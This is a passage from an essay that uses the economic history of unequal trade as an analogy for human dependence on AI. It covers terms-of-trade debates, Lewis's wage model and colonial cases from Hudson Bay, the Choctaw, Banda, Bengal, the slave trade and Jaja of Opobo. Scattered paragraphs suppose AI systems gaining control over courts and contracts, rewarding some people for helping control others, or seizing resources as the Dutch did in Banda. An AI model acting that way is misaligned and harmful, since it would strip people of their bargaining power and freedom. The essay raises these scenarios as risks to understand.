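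Law can also weaken the link between dependence and power. In 1945 Hirschman proposed limiting governments' control over their own trade policies so that no country could use trade as a weapon. The European Union has done this among its members, which cannot lawfully impose sanctions on each other's goods. When Liu and Yang repeated their analysis for the 15 countries that were members before their sample begins, they found no clear link between trade power and diplomatic activity. This fits Hirschman's proposal, though the sample is small. Law could do the same between humans and AI systems only if a comparable authority were strong enough to restrain both.

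The way out of unequal dependence that people control most directly is to stay able to manage without AI. Hospitals could keep enough doctors to treat patients during a long outage, and grid operators could practise running the network by hand. This would reduce what humans would lose if trade with the AI stopped, even if it didn't increase what the AI would lose. But it would cost money even in years when the AI worked normally, so a hospital that cut its reserve doctors could charge less than one that kept them.

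## What the long history of export prices shows

Trade between unequal partners usually continues without a break, and the weaker side's gains then depend on the prices it gets from year to year. Poor countries that sell raw materials to rich ones have left a long record of such prices, and economists have argued since 1950 about whether these prices tend to fall.

### The case for decline

*The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) traces the argument to two works from May 1950, an article by the economist Hans Singer and the English edition of a United Nations study by the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch. Both held that countries exporting food and raw materials get fewer and fewer manufactured goods in return.

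According to British trade figures in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950), a quantity of raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactures in 1876–80 bought 86 in 1906–10 and 64 in 1936–38. Prebisch had expected manufactures to become relatively cheap instead, because productivity seemed to be growing faster in industry than in farming and mining.

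He explained the puzzle with an example in which productivity rises by 20% in raw materials and by 60% in industry. If prices fell in line with costs, producers in both sectors could buy 40% more finished goods. If incomes instead rose by 80% in industry and by only 20% in raw materials, industrial producers could buy 68% more and raw-material producers 12% more.

Prebisch thought incomes diverged in this way because of booms and slumps. In a boom, raw-material prices rise quickly, and factory workers win higher wages. In the slump that follows, those workers resist pay cuts, so the pressure to reduce costs falls on farmers and miners abroad, who are less organised. Prebisch doubted organising would be enough to protect them. If they refused to accept less, factories would cut production and buy fewer raw materials until incomes abroad fell anyway.

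Singer put more weight on demand. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials, so exporters of these goods benefit less from growth elsewhere. If an AI economy grew quickly but needed only a fixed amount of human work, the people selling that work would likewise benefit less from its growth.

The British figures probably exaggerate the decline, because import prices included shipping and export prices did not. Suppose cotton sells for 100 in Liverpool, including 40 for shipping. If shipping falls to 10 and the Liverpool price to 85, British statistics show a 15% fall, but the exporter's receipts rise from 60 to 75. Prebisch also regretted that the figures did not account for improvements in manufactured goods.

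### Which goods fell, and since when

Longer records give the thesis partial support. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), by David Harvey and three co-authors, tested the prices of 25 goods relative to manufactures, some of them back to 1650. Eleven fell significantly over all or part of the period, and none of the other fourteen rose significantly. Later work by Harvey, Kellard and colleagues found a downward trend from 1650 to 2010 that mostly grew steeper. But *Unit roots, flexible trends and the Prebisch-Singer hypothesis* (Winkelried, 2015) used tests that allow for long swings in prices and found only limited support.

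In *From Boom to Bust*, Jacks (2017) compared the prices of 40 commodities between 1850 and 2015, adjusted for US consumer prices. Goods that people grow have mostly become cheaper, while several that they extract from the ground have become more expensive.

| Long-run real price | Goods |
|---|---|
| Falling since 1900 | Grains, crops such as coffee and cotton, hides, pork, aluminium, bauxite, iron ore, lead, sulphur |
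| Rising since 1900 | Oil, natural gas, precious metals, lamb, chromium, manganese |
| Rising since 1950 | Copper, nickel, potash |
| Higher over the long run, but below their peaks in the 1970s | Beef, coal, steel |

Any overall trend therefore depends on how much weight each good gets. Jacks weights them by the value of their production in 1975, when oil made up 24% of the total. Equal weights would make rye as important as oil. In an update that runs to 2023, Jacks finds that average real prices have risen by 41% since 1900, 47% since 1950 and 16% since 1975. A country that sells only coffee doesn't benefit from a rise in the average if the price of coffee falls.

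*Terms of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller 2026), the newest re-examination, covers a shorter period and almost all traded goods. Keller finds that the prices of farm goods and manufactures rose by similar amounts between 1962 and 2025, about 500% before adjusting for inflation. Mining prices rose slightly more slowly. Fuel prices rose much faster, mostly because of the two oil shocks of the 1970s. Keller stresses that the results neither confirm nor refute the Prebisch–Singer thesis, because the trend depends so much on the dates chosen.

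So the weaker side's prices need not fall. The contrast between crops and oil suggests that sellers do better when buyers cannot easily expand supply. Human labour is like oil in one way, since nobody can quickly produce more adults. But if AI could do the same work, buyers would have a substitute they could make in factories.

Small price differences can add up to a lot of wealth. In *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, Nievas and Piketty (2025) simulated what would have happened if raw materials had cost 20% more from 1800 to 1914. By 1914, Latin America and South and South-East Asia would have been large creditors, and Europe a large debtor. Keller uses a similar method and acknowledges that it leaves out changes in production and demand. Buyers facing a 20% higher price might have bought less or found other suppliers, so the simulations are a better guide to how much wealth depended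 on prices than to how much exporters could have obtained.

### The price of coffee and the pay for a day's work

Terms of trade measure what a unit of exports buys, but living standards depend on what people can buy with an hour of work. If a coffee grower learns to harvest twice as much in a day and the price falls by a third, the terms of trade worsen, but a day's work earns a third more.

The United Nations report from which Prebisch took his figures dismissed the idea that exporters' own rising productivity had lowered their prices, because living standards had risen faster in industrial countries. It also acknowledged that data on productivity in poor countries were "almost entirely lacking". The gap in living standards is weak evidence, since poor countries could have lagged either because their productivity grew slowly or because it grew quickly and buyers got the benefit.

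*Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy* measures trade in hours of work instead of prices. It estimates that the goods rich countries imported from poorer countries in 2021 took 826 billion more hours to produce than the goods they exported in return. The gap shows how little an hour of work in a poor country earns in world trade, but trade may not have caused the low pay, because the same workers might have earned even less without it.

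The economist Arthur Lewis proposed in 1954 that an export worker's pay depends on what that worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a tropical worker can grow 10 kg of food or 5 kg of coffee in a day, and a worker in a temperate country can produce 60 kg of food or 30 metres of cloth. Both regions grow food, and workers can switch freely between jobs. A kilogram of coffee must cost 2 kg of food, because at a higher price tropical farmers would switch to coffee until the price fell, and at a lower price they would leave it. By the same reasoning, a metre of cloth costs 2 kg of food.

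The table shows the effect of doubling productivity in one activity at a time.

| | Cloth that 1 kg of coffee buys | Tropical worker's daily pay | Coffee that a temperate worker's daily pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 metre | 10 kg of food or 5 metres of cloth | 30 kg |
| Coffee productivity doubles | 0.5 metres | 10 kg of food or 5 metres of cloth | 60 kg |
| Tropical food productivity doubles | 2 metres | 20 kg of food or 10 metres of cloth | 15 kg |
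| Cloth productivity doubles | 2 metres | 10 kg of food or 10 metres of cloth | 30 kg |

When coffee growers become twice as productive, their terms of trade halve, their pay does not change, and coffee drinkers get the whole gain. Growers earn more only if they have a better alternative, such as more productive food farms, or if the things they buy become cheaper. Lewis used this reasoning to explain why tropical exporters of tea and rubber earned far less than Australian exporters of wool, though both sold raw materials. The tropical exporters competed with farmers whose land yielded about 700 pounds of grain an acre around 1900, compared with about 1,600 in Britain.

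The model depends on a large reserve of food farmers ready to switch to coffee. It therefore applies to human work for AI only if people have more hours to sell than the AI side wants to buy. In the earlier example of a hundred humans selling maintenance to a million AI units, suppose new tools double what each person can do but make AI no better at maintenance.

If the AI side needs far more maintenance than people can supply, its own costs keep the price of maintenance at 10 units of research per unit. A worker who sold one unit now sells two, so pay doubles from 10 to 20 and people keep the whole gain. If the AI side wants only 40 units of maintenance, people compete for the work and the price falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Each worker then sells two units but still earns 0.1, so the AI side gets the whole gain.

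Restrepo's wage, which equals the value of the compute a worker saves, applies when AI already does some of the same work. The cost of that compute is the most an employer will pay. The least a worker will accept is what they could get by providing for themselves, which is the alternative in Lewis's model. In a crowded market, people would therefore gain more from getting better at providing for themselves than from getting better at serving AI.

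Lewis also saw a political danger. If employers have to pay only slightly more than people can earn on their own farms, they profit when those farms do badly. He accused the colonial powers in Africa of impoverishing farmers and pushing them into low-paid work by taking their land, demanding forced labour and imposing taxes.

### Better prices and fewer workshops

Prebisch's figures began soon after a long period of rising export prices for many poor countries. In *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (2008), the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson found that these countries' terms of trade improved much more in the century before 1870 than afterwards. The earlier improvement came as factories made cloth and other manufactures cheaper, industrial countries wanted more raw materials, and better transport let exporters keep more of the final price.

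When cotton buys more cloth, growing cotton becomes more profitable than weaving. Williamson argued that the price boom therefore drew land and workers out of manufacturing across much of the poor world, although the simplest reading of trade theory suggests the boom should have helped these countries. He also found that between 1870 and 1939, better terms of trade went with faster long-run growth in rich industrial countries but not in poor ones. One possible reason is that factories gave workers and managers more chances to learn new techniques than plantations did.

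India lost more industry than almost anywhere else. David Clingingsmith and Williamson cite estimates in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008) that India produced about 25% of the world's industrial output in 1750 and only 2% in 1900. Much of that drop reflects the growth of industry elsewhere, and eighteenth-century output figures are rough. The cloth market gives a more direct measure. Imports supplied about 5% of the cloth Indians bought in the early 1830s and more than half by the late 1870s.

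Clingingsmith and Williamson found two main causes of the decline of India's textile industry. In the late eighteenth century, the breakup of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts made grain more expensive. Weavers needed higher money wages to buy food, so Indian cloth became less competitive abroad. From about 1810, the falling price of British factory cloth mattered more. East India Company rule makes this history harder to interpret, because India did not choose its own trade policy.

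A country can lose an industry without becoming poorer. A former weaver who grows cotton may be able to buy more cloth. But if the trade stops, the country no longer has enough weavers to clothe itself, and training new ones takes years. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the country has become more vulnerable, so a supplier of cloth can threaten it more effectively. Good export prices can weaken a country's bargaining position by leading it to give up its alternatives. People who abandoned their other skills to do whatever AI paid for best would run the same risk.

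### The cost of unstable prices

An exporter can suffer from price swings even if the average price never changes. A family that needs 80 units a year and earns 150 and 50 in alternate years earns 100 on average, but it can get through a bad year only if it has saved or can borrow 30. Governments that depend on export taxes have the same problem on a larger scale, and investors may hesitate to build anything that takes years to pay off.

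Jacks estimated how swings in export prices affected Australia, a rich country with well-developed banks. Between 1900 and 2010, a full-scale boom in the prices of its exports raised national output by about 0.7% relative to its recent trend, too little to distinguish from chance. A full-scale bust lowered it by 5.8%. If losses in bad years are this much larger than gains in good ones, a country can lose from unstable prices even when the rises and falls average out. Williamson likewise found that unstable terms of trade slowed growth in poor countries, which usually relied on a narrower range of exports than rich ones did.

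Wages tied to the cost of compute could be unstable in a similar way. A new chip factory or a more efficient algorithm might suddenly lower the cost of replacing a worker, and a chip shortage might raise it again. People with savings could wait for wages to recover, but people living payday to payday would have to accept whatever was on offer.

### West Africa's boom before partition

After Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, merchants in West Africa gradually turned to other exports. The British used palm oil to make soap and candles and to lubricate machinery, and French factories pressed West African groundnuts for their oil. By the 1880s, European governments were competing to seize the region. Many historians linked this scramble to falling prices. They argued that as profits shrank, European merchants quarrelled with African middlemen and asked their governments to intervene.

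*An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, 2018) challenges that account with new trade data. The paper finds that African export prices rose sharply between 1835 and 1885, in a boom comparable to those in other poor regions, then fell about as sharply under colonial rule. The turning point came around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory.

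In their interpretation, half a century of good prices made the region more attractive to seize. Suppose, for example, that a shipment of groundnuts costs 5 to produce and sells for 10, and that conquering and governing the area would cost 7 per shipment. A conqueror who taxed away the whole profit would get 5, so conquest would lose money. If the price rose to 15, the local producers' profit would double to 10, and conquest would become profitable.

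Comparing France with Britain, the two main colonial powers, further tests the argument. According to the trade records in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?*, which run from 1808 to 1939, West Africa mattered far more to French imperial trade than to British. The terms of trade for West African goods sold to France also peaked in the 1880s. Both findings fit France's leading role in the conquest of the interior. Around 1880, France began pushing inland from Senegal, building forts and a railway towards the Niger River.

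The evidence makes profit a plausible motive but does not show that it was decisive. French officers wanted glory and promotion, governments feared being shut out by rivals, and better rifles and the malaria drug quinine made conquest easier. Most of Latin America also had an export boom in the nineteenth century but kept its independence. High prices increased what a conqueror could gain, but the danger of conquest also depended on who had the means to attempt it and how well the inhabitants could resist.

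In an earlier version of the study, Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2015) found that exports grew faster under colonial rule and that Africa specialised further in raw materials, even though their prices had begun a long decline. African export prices collapsed again in the 1970s and began to recover only around 1995–2000, according to the African Economic History Network's summary of the research. Exports could therefore grow even when prices were falling and Africans had lost political control.

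### Why a good price is not a guarantee

Even a complete price series cannot show how the two sides divide the gains from trade. Suppose that cotton sells for 10 and the grower would have accepted 4. The grower gains 6, which is most of the total gain of 8 if the buyer would have paid up to 12, but only a sixth of the total gain of 36 if the buyer would have paid up to 40. A rising price shows that the division is moving in the grower's favour only if the grower's minimum and the buyer's maximum stay the same. Prices also don't show how sellers obtained their labour. Nievas and Piketty count forced labour among the reasons that raw materials were cheap in the nineteenth century, and some of the people who picked cotton received none of the price.

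Security depends on things that export prices don't measure, such as how hard the seller would be to conquer and how strong its allies are. A high price can help a seller pay for weapons, but it also gives others more reason to attack. The danger is greatest when most of the value lies in land or minerals, which are easier to seize than skilled work.

The threat can also come from the sellers' own rulers. In *Africa's Mineral Transition in Long-Term Perspective*, Frankema and Meier zu Selhausen (2026) followed African exports from 1850 to 2020 to find out why crops had declined relative to minerals. The records point to political violence and to governments that took too much of what farmers earned, rather than to the explanation economists often give, that mining booms drew money and workers away from farms.

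## Colonial trade that ended in dependence or conquest

Export prices alone don't show whether sellers stayed free to sell. Between 1600 and 1900, European companies and governments traded with many peoples in the Americas, Asia and Africa whom they later ruled, taxed or drove off their land. Some of those peoples had bargained well for generations. Their histories help identify why valued trading partners became subjects, and how much of the harm came from trade itself rather than from war, disease or settlers.

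### Beaver pelts and rival buyers

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670, bought beaver pelts at posts around Hudson Bay to supply Europe's hat makers. It had few employees there and did not want land. Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa people trapped the animals, carried the pelts to the posts and exchanged them for guns, kettles, cloth and tobacco. The company had nobody else who could do this work. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) describes a trade in which neither side could coerce the other.

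The company's accounts measure the terms of trade with unusual precision. They valued everything in "made beaver", the price of one prime pelt. In 1730, Native traders brought furs with a list price of 47,656 made beaver to York Factory, the largest post, and left with goods and gifts listed at 33,734. Carlos and Lewis express this as a price index of 70.8. A rise in the index means that the same furs bought more goods. A figure below 100 does not mean that the company cheated anyone, because the list prices were only a bookkeeping device.

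In a later overview of the fur trade, Carlos and Lewis give the index for two posts and the price of pelts in London. The London figures in the table are averages of the yearly prices they report.

| Years | London price of a pelt, in shillings | Index at Fort Albany | Index at York Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1724–31 | 7.3 | About 70 | About 70 |
| 1732–37 | 7.8 | 81 in 1732, then rising | About 70 |
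| 1750–54 | 12.3 | Higher still | Up to 115 |

Pelts sold for about 5.3 shillings in London between 1713 and 1722, and the price rose by nearly 40% before Native traders at Fort Albany got better terms. Their terms improved in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the area. At York Factory, fur prices jumped in 1738, the year La Vérendrye set up a post in its hinterland. From 1732 to 1737, the two English posts supplied the same London market, but only the one with a new French competitor had clearly raised what it paid for furs. High European demand made it possible for the company to pay more, but it seems to have done so only when it faced a second buyer.

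Native traders also bargained over quality. Hatchets with small cracks shattered in the northern winter, so people who had travelled hundreds of miles to a post refused them. In 1739 the manager of York Factory sent London a list of nineteen unpopular goods, including weak gunpowder and rings too wide for most women's fingers. The company also did much of the work of communicating, which suggests that a buyer that really needs its suppliers will go to some trouble to understand them. It sent boys of about fourteen to learn Cree, and by 1702 it had printed copies of a Cree dictionary for its posts.

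The hunters had a strong outside option, since Carlos and Lewis estimate that at least 75–80% of Native labour in the region still went into hunting for food, gathering and other work outside the fur trade. Earlier historians often blamed alcohol for ruining Native traders, but until the late 1740s it made up less than a tenth of the value of the goods they received at York Factory. The trade further south may have been different. In 1772, several chiefs of the Choctaw, a nation in what is now Mississippi, complained that rum was pouring into their country like a great sea.

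Competition between buyers raised the price of each pelt, but higher prices encouraged overhunting, which left the Native sellers with fewer pelts to bargain with. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver pelts a year between 1700 and 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770. Carlos and Lewis's simulations suggest that beaver numbers fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest. Native custom kept outsiders from trapping for trade on another group's land but let them kill beaver for food, so a hunter who spared an animal could not count on finding it the next year.

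### After the companies merged

Britain took Canada from France in 1763, but Montreal merchants soon replaced the French as the Hudson's Bay Company's competitors and formed the North West Company. Native traders again played the two sides off against each other. That ended in 1821, when the two companies merged. The merged company was the only buyer across most of the region until the late 1840s.

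George Simpson, who ran the Hudson's Bay Company's operations, closed dozens of posts, according to *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)*. The historian Theodore Binnema, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101*, wrote that the company also cut its range of goods and "drove a harder bargain". The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's *Simpson, George (1787–1860)* reports that in 1822 Simpson wanted to keep Native people in a "proper state of subordination" by making them dependent on the company. They would get credit and ammunition only if they proved they were working harder.

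The company also paid in goods instead of money, so people had to sell their furs to whichever trader they wanted to buy from. It began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer, according to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*.

Even so, Simpson did not think the trappers were helpless. In *Alcohol & the Fur Trade*, a letter of May 1822, he reported them as saying that they could soon get used to wearing skins again, as their forefathers had. He had a motive to play down their need for cloth, because he was arguing against restrictions on liquor. But the remark fits the evidence that most of their economy lay outside the trade. A single buyer can worsen the terms for people who can still feed and clothe themselves, but cannot make them work.

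Native peoples' worst losses came mainly from causes other than the fur trade. Smallpox killed a large part of the Native population west of Hudson Bay in 1781–82. In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company transferred its territory to Canada without the consent of the people living there. The company had profited for two centuries from having skilled hunters spread across the forests, but Canada wanted land for farmers and had much less use for the hunters. It negotiated treaties with the plains peoples while the bison they lived on were disappearing, partly because of commercial hunting.

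### Deerskins, debts and land

European empires wanted the Choctaw as military allies as well as suppliers of deerskins. France gave them guns, cloth and other presents on top of what its traders paid for skins. English traders arrived in 1729, and that year a chief named Patlaco complained to a French official that a French trader gave twenty bullets for a deerskin while the English gave twice as many. *The Poor Red Man and the Great Father* (Van Hoak, 2003) describes how Choctaw leaders used such comparisons for decades. *From Power to Profit* points out that the presents included the guns and powder hunters needed, so they also lowered the cost of hunting.

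When France withdrew in 1763, British officials tried to replace presents with ordinary trade and warned the Choctaw to stop going from one nation to another. Choctaw warriors responded by robbing traders and refusing to pay debts, but the British did not give way until the American Revolution, when they needed allies against Spain and the rebels. Both sides then gave many presents. Spain and the United States continued the rivalry until a treaty settled their border in 1795. By 1801 the United States was linking its payments to the surrender of land.

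Historians disagree about how dependent the Choctaw became on trade. White (1983), in *The Roots of Dependency*, argues that the market and liquor destabilised their society, and that overhunting of deer left them destitute before the United States removed them from their land in the 1830s. White's evidence includes speeches from 1772 in which chiefs called themselves poor and helpless. Van Hoak answers that the Choctaw had spoken to Europeans this way for decades, even when they were doing well. In Choctaw families, a father owed his children kindness, but authority over them belonged to their mother's brother, so a chief who called a foreign king "father" was asking for presents without promising obedience.

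Van Hoak's *Untangling the Roots of Dependency* (1999) argues persuasively that the chiefs' speeches are poor evidence of poverty if chiefs made them in good years as well as bad. The speeches do not settle whether the deer were running out. Van Hoak also argues that the Choctaw adapted and kept some economic independence before and after their removal.

American intentions are easier to establish. In *To Governor William H. Harrison* (Jefferson, 1803), a private letter dated 27 February, the president described how the government could use trade to acquire Native land. Government trading houses would sell goods at cost, driving out private traders, who had to make a profit. Jefferson hoped that respected and powerful members of each nation would borrow heavily from the trading houses, since people who could not repay their debts became willing to give up land. The government would also encourage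 Native people to farm, so that they would no longer need large forests for hunting.

This plan resembles Hirschman's account of German trade in the 1930s, in which generous terms made the weaker side more dependent. But Jefferson also relied on the threat of force. He thought that Native people must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If a tribe went to war, the United States would seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi. He was also in a hurry, because French troops were expected in New Orleans and he predicted that people hoping for French protection would "immediately stiffen" against selling land. France sold Louisiana to the United States about two months later, so the protection never came.

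Jefferson also said he wanted peace and hoped that some Native people would become citizens. The letter is evidence of a strategy, and the treaties that followed show that debt helped transfer land, although much of the money was owed to a private firm. American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805* recounts that the trading house Panton, Leslie & Company claimed $46,000 from the Choctaw and asked to take land as payment. The government refused to let the firm have the land but was willing to take it for itself, paying the Choctaw money that went to their creditors. The *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805*, published by Oklahoma State University, set aside $48,000 of a $50,500 payment for debts to merchants and traders and for claims of damage.

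The neighbouring Chickasaw lost land in a similar deal. Their leaders first said they had no land to sell, according to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government in order to pay $20,000*. A US agent then presented them with $20,000 of Chickasaw debts to trading companies, and in July 1805 the nation gave up 2.25 million acres to have those debts paid. The price was less than a cent an acre, when the government was charging settlers at least $2. The costs of surveying and selling land cannot explain a two-hundredfold difference.

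Some leaders still used these talks to their advantage. Nichols (2017), in *Dispossession and Integration*, argues that the Chickasaw won commercial rights along new roads and that clearing old debts helped them expand their trade. Their position in the market improved while they lost much of their territory. Other southern nations could bargain with their military strength until the Creek War of 1813–14. After that, they had to rely more on land, as AccessGenealogy's *Choctaw Trade and Coexistence in the Nation* notes.

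Trade and debt weakened the Choctaw, but they lost their land because the United States had the power to remove them. By the 1820s many Choctaw were farming crops and livestock for sale, but their economic success gave the government no reason to let them stay. White settlers wanted the same soil for cotton and could force enslaved people to work it. After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, the United States pressed the Choctaw to move west, and many died on the way.

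### Nutmeg without its growers

In the early seventeenth century, the Banda Islands in what is now eastern Indonesia were the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. By the usual measures of trade, the islanders had a strong bargaining position, because these spices were extremely valuable and Asian, English and Dutch merchants all wanted to buy them. But the islanders imported much of their food and had no force that could match a large European fleet.

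The Dutch East India Company pressed the leaders of the Banda Islands to sell nutmeg only to it, but many islanders kept trading with others. In 1621 Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen invaded Great Banda, the island that produced most of the nutmeg. He wanted to secure a Dutch monopoly (Miske, 2023). Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* records that most of the dead were people who had fled to the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship. The Dutch deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta, and tortured and executed 44 chiefs. *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)* cites an estimate that the islands lost 90% of their indigenous population.

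The company then divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who had to sell all their spice to the company. Enslaved people did most of the work. So many died that the company had to keep bringing in more, sometimes from its other territories. It also sent some of the deported islanders back because it needed their knowledge of the trees. The planters' system lasted until 1873, long after growers elsewhere had planted nutmeg.

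The conquest of Banda fits the worry about AI most closely. A company with enough soldiers could seize the trees that buyers needed and replace most of the people who tended them. The islanders' expertise was valuable and replacing them was expensive, but it was still worthwhile for the Dutch, who wanted to keep both the growers' income and the spice that had been going to rival buyers. Competition among buyers had helped the islanders get good prices, and the Dutch meant the conquest to end it.

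Almost all of the harm came from force, although trade was the motive. Geography partly explains the contrast with Hudson Bay. Nutmeg trees grew on a few small islands that ships could surround. Beaver lived across nearly a million square kilometres of forest, and no company could have guarded every stream or found enough other people able to trap there through the winter. A monopoly on a valuable resource may therefore protect its owner less than skills that are scattered and hard to copy.

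### Bengal weavers and a buyer that became the government

In the first half of the eighteenth century, Bengal's weavers sold cotton and silk cloth to Indian and other Asian merchants and to the Dutch, French and English East India companies. Merchants usually paid part of the price in advance so that weavers could buy yarn and food while they worked. In many parts of India, a weaver who received a better offer could return the advance and sell the cloth elsewhere. The English company had to compete for the weavers' work because British workshops could not yet make comparable cloth as cheaply.

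The East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the province's taxes. Prakash (2007), in *From Negotiation to Coercion*, argues that this political authority changed how the Company bought cloth, from a market to a system based on coercing merchants and weavers. Its agents could force weavers to accept advance payments, place guards over their work and punish them for selling to anyone else.

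William Bolts, a merchant who had worked for the Company, wrote in 1772 that its agents set prices 15% to 40% below what the same cloth would fetch in a public market. The Company had expelled Bolts from Bengal and he held a grudge, so his figures may be too high. But the Company's own later regulations barred weavers who owed it cloth from working for other buyers until they had delivered. Weavers therefore lost the right to return an advance and work for someone else, which had kept buyers in competition.

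Control of taxation also changed how the Company paid for cloth. Before 1765, it bought most of its Bengal cloth with silver from abroad, so Bengal gained silver in return for the cloth it gave up. Afterwards the Company could buy cloth with taxes collected from Bengal's own farmers. The weavers were still paid, and each sale still looked like trade, but the province as a whole received nothing for cloth bought this way and sent abroad.

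Historians disagree about how much control the Company had over weavers. Some point out that many buyers remained and that the Company often failed to get as much cloth as it wanted. Getting enough became harder in the last decades of the century, which suggests that weavers kept finding other customers. A well-known story that the Company cut off weavers' thumbs is false. These objections weaken the claim that the Company had total control, but they don't disprove coercion, since a government can punish many sellers without being able to monitor all of them.

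A drought and famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population, and the Company kept collecting taxes during the famine, so the effects of low cloth prices are hard to separate from those of hunger and taxation. The later collapse of Indian textiles had other causes, mainly cheap factory cloth. Between 1757 and 1765, the weavers remained as skilled as before and the Company still wanted their cloth, but it gained the power to set the rules for their other customers. If AIs gained similar control over courts and contracts, people could lose bargaining power even while the AIs still depended on their work.

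### A trade whose sellers were not its victims

European ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved people from Africa across the Atlantic between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. For most of that time, Europeans could not conquer much of West Africa. Malaria and yellow fever killed many who tried to stay, and African armies controlled the land beyond the coastal forts. African rulers and merchants sold captives for cloth, metals, guns and other goods, and often charged Europeans fees for permission to trade. During the eighteenth century, the price of a captive rose several times over.

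Measured by export prices, these sellers were doing well. But the captives lost their freedom and often their lives, and calculating only the gains to buyers and sellers leaves out those losses. When one person can sell another, trade can make both buyer and seller richer and give each a reason to seize more people.

Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, tried to measure the lasting damage by estimating how many captives came from each present-day country, using shipping records and documents that gave enslaved people's ethnic origins. Countries that lost more people for their size had lower incomes in 2000. According to Harvard Magazine's *Slavery's Sway*, Nunn's estimates suggest that the slave trades could account for up to 47% of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world.

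The correlation could also arise because slavers took more people from places that were already poor. VoxEU's *Understanding the long-run effects of Africa's slave trades* acknowledges this possibility, which Nunn examined in two ways. Historical accounts suggest that slavers bought heavily from densely settled and relatively prosperous regions, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Nunn also used each region's distance from overseas slave markets to predict how many people it lost, and found that the predicted losses had a similar relationship with later income. This test works only if distance affected incomes mainly through the slave trade, which is difficult to prove. The sample includes only about fifty countries, and neighbouring ones share much of their history. The slave trade probably did serious, lasting harm, but how much of the income gap it explains is much less certain.

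One explanation for the damage is that the trade turned neighbours against each other. A ruler who refused to sell captives might lack the guns to resist a neighbour who sold them. Suppose two kingdoms would each have 10 if neither raided the other. A ruler who raids gains 4 from selling captives, and the victim kingdom loses 8. Each ruler gains 4 by raiding, whatever the other does, but if both raid, each kingdom ends up with 6. Both rulers trade with the European buyers voluntarily, yet both kingdoms would have been better off if the buyers had never come.

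The economist Warren Whatley tested this idea with yearly records of the eighteenth-century British trade. Unusually large shipments of gunpowder to Africa were followed by more slave exports, which then attracted more gunpowder. Shipments of non-military goods did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that weapons helped increase the slave trade, though national shipping totals cannot show what happened in particular wars. Rulers also fought for reasons of their own, and some conflicts would have produced captives anyway.

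Historians have long disagreed about how freely African sellers acted. Walter Rodney saw them as trapped in a trade that European demand had shaped. John Thornton argued that Europeans lacked the power to force African states to take part, and that rulers controlled the terms. These views can both be partly true, because in the example of the two kingdoms no European has to force a ruler to sell, but each ruler has less freedom to refuse once the neighbours are selling. People bargaining with an AI could face a similar choice if it rewarded some of them for helping it control the others.

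Selling captives did not permanently protect the sellers. Dahomey grew powerful partly through this trade and stayed independent until France conquered it in the 1890s. By then, European governments had banned the slave trade and could send armies inland at far less risk.

### Jaja and the palm oil rivers

As the slave trade declined, palm oil became the main export of the Niger Delta. European ships waited near the coast while African middlemen bought oil inland. Jaja, a former slave who had become a wealthy trader in the town of Bonny, broke away and founded the state of Opobo in 1870. *Ja Ja of Opobo* explains that his new capital stood at the mouth of the Imo River, the main route between the coast and the areas that produced the oil.

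*Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897* (Lobban, 2021) shows how carefully Jaja protected this position. In 1873 Britain recognised him as king in a treaty that closed the upper river to European traders. Britain did not then want to pay to protect those traders. In 1884, rivalry with other European powers led Britain to collect treaties of protection along the coast. Its consul assured Jaja that "the Queen does not want to take your country or your markets", but Jaja still struck out the clause on free trade before signing.

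British merchants then formed a cartel to reduce what they paid African traders. Jaja broke it by offering one member, the Glasgow firm Miller, Brother and Company, a large share of his trade if it left. The remaining firms decided to go upriver and buy the oil themselves. Steamers had made this practical, so the firms no longer needed Jaja as a middleman unless he could keep them out. He turned back their European agents and had their African agents flogged.

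The merchants asked for a warship. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, reviewed the treaties and saw no cause for war "according to any sort of rules of international right". The government promised an investigation. But in September 1887 Harry Johnston, the acting consul, telegraphed for permission to remove Jaja. Ten minutes before his request reached London, the government had sent him a message approving his earlier actions, and he took it as a reply. He invited Jaja to a meeting, promising not to use force. When Jaja came, Johnston told him to go to Accra for an inquiry or face attack, and Jaja left within an hour.

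The admiral who held the inquiry found no proof that Jaja had blocked trade with the main inland market but convicted him on other charges, including that he had not loyally carried out the treaty. He concluded, "Your presence in the river would be fatal to peace and progress." Britain exiled Jaja to the West Indies. It agreed to let him go home when his health failed, but he died on the way, in Tenerife, in 1891.

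Jaja had done nearly everything a weaker trader could do within the rules. He held a useful position, divided his buyers, read his contracts and sent envoys to London, where officials privately accepted much of his case. None of this helped once a local British official had a gunboat and his government preferred ratifying his mistake to reversing it. Nana Olomu, another palm oil trader who had refused the free-trade clause, concluded that he should not attend meetings with British officials. British forces attacked his town in 1894, and he was then tried in a court with no lawyers and exiled too.

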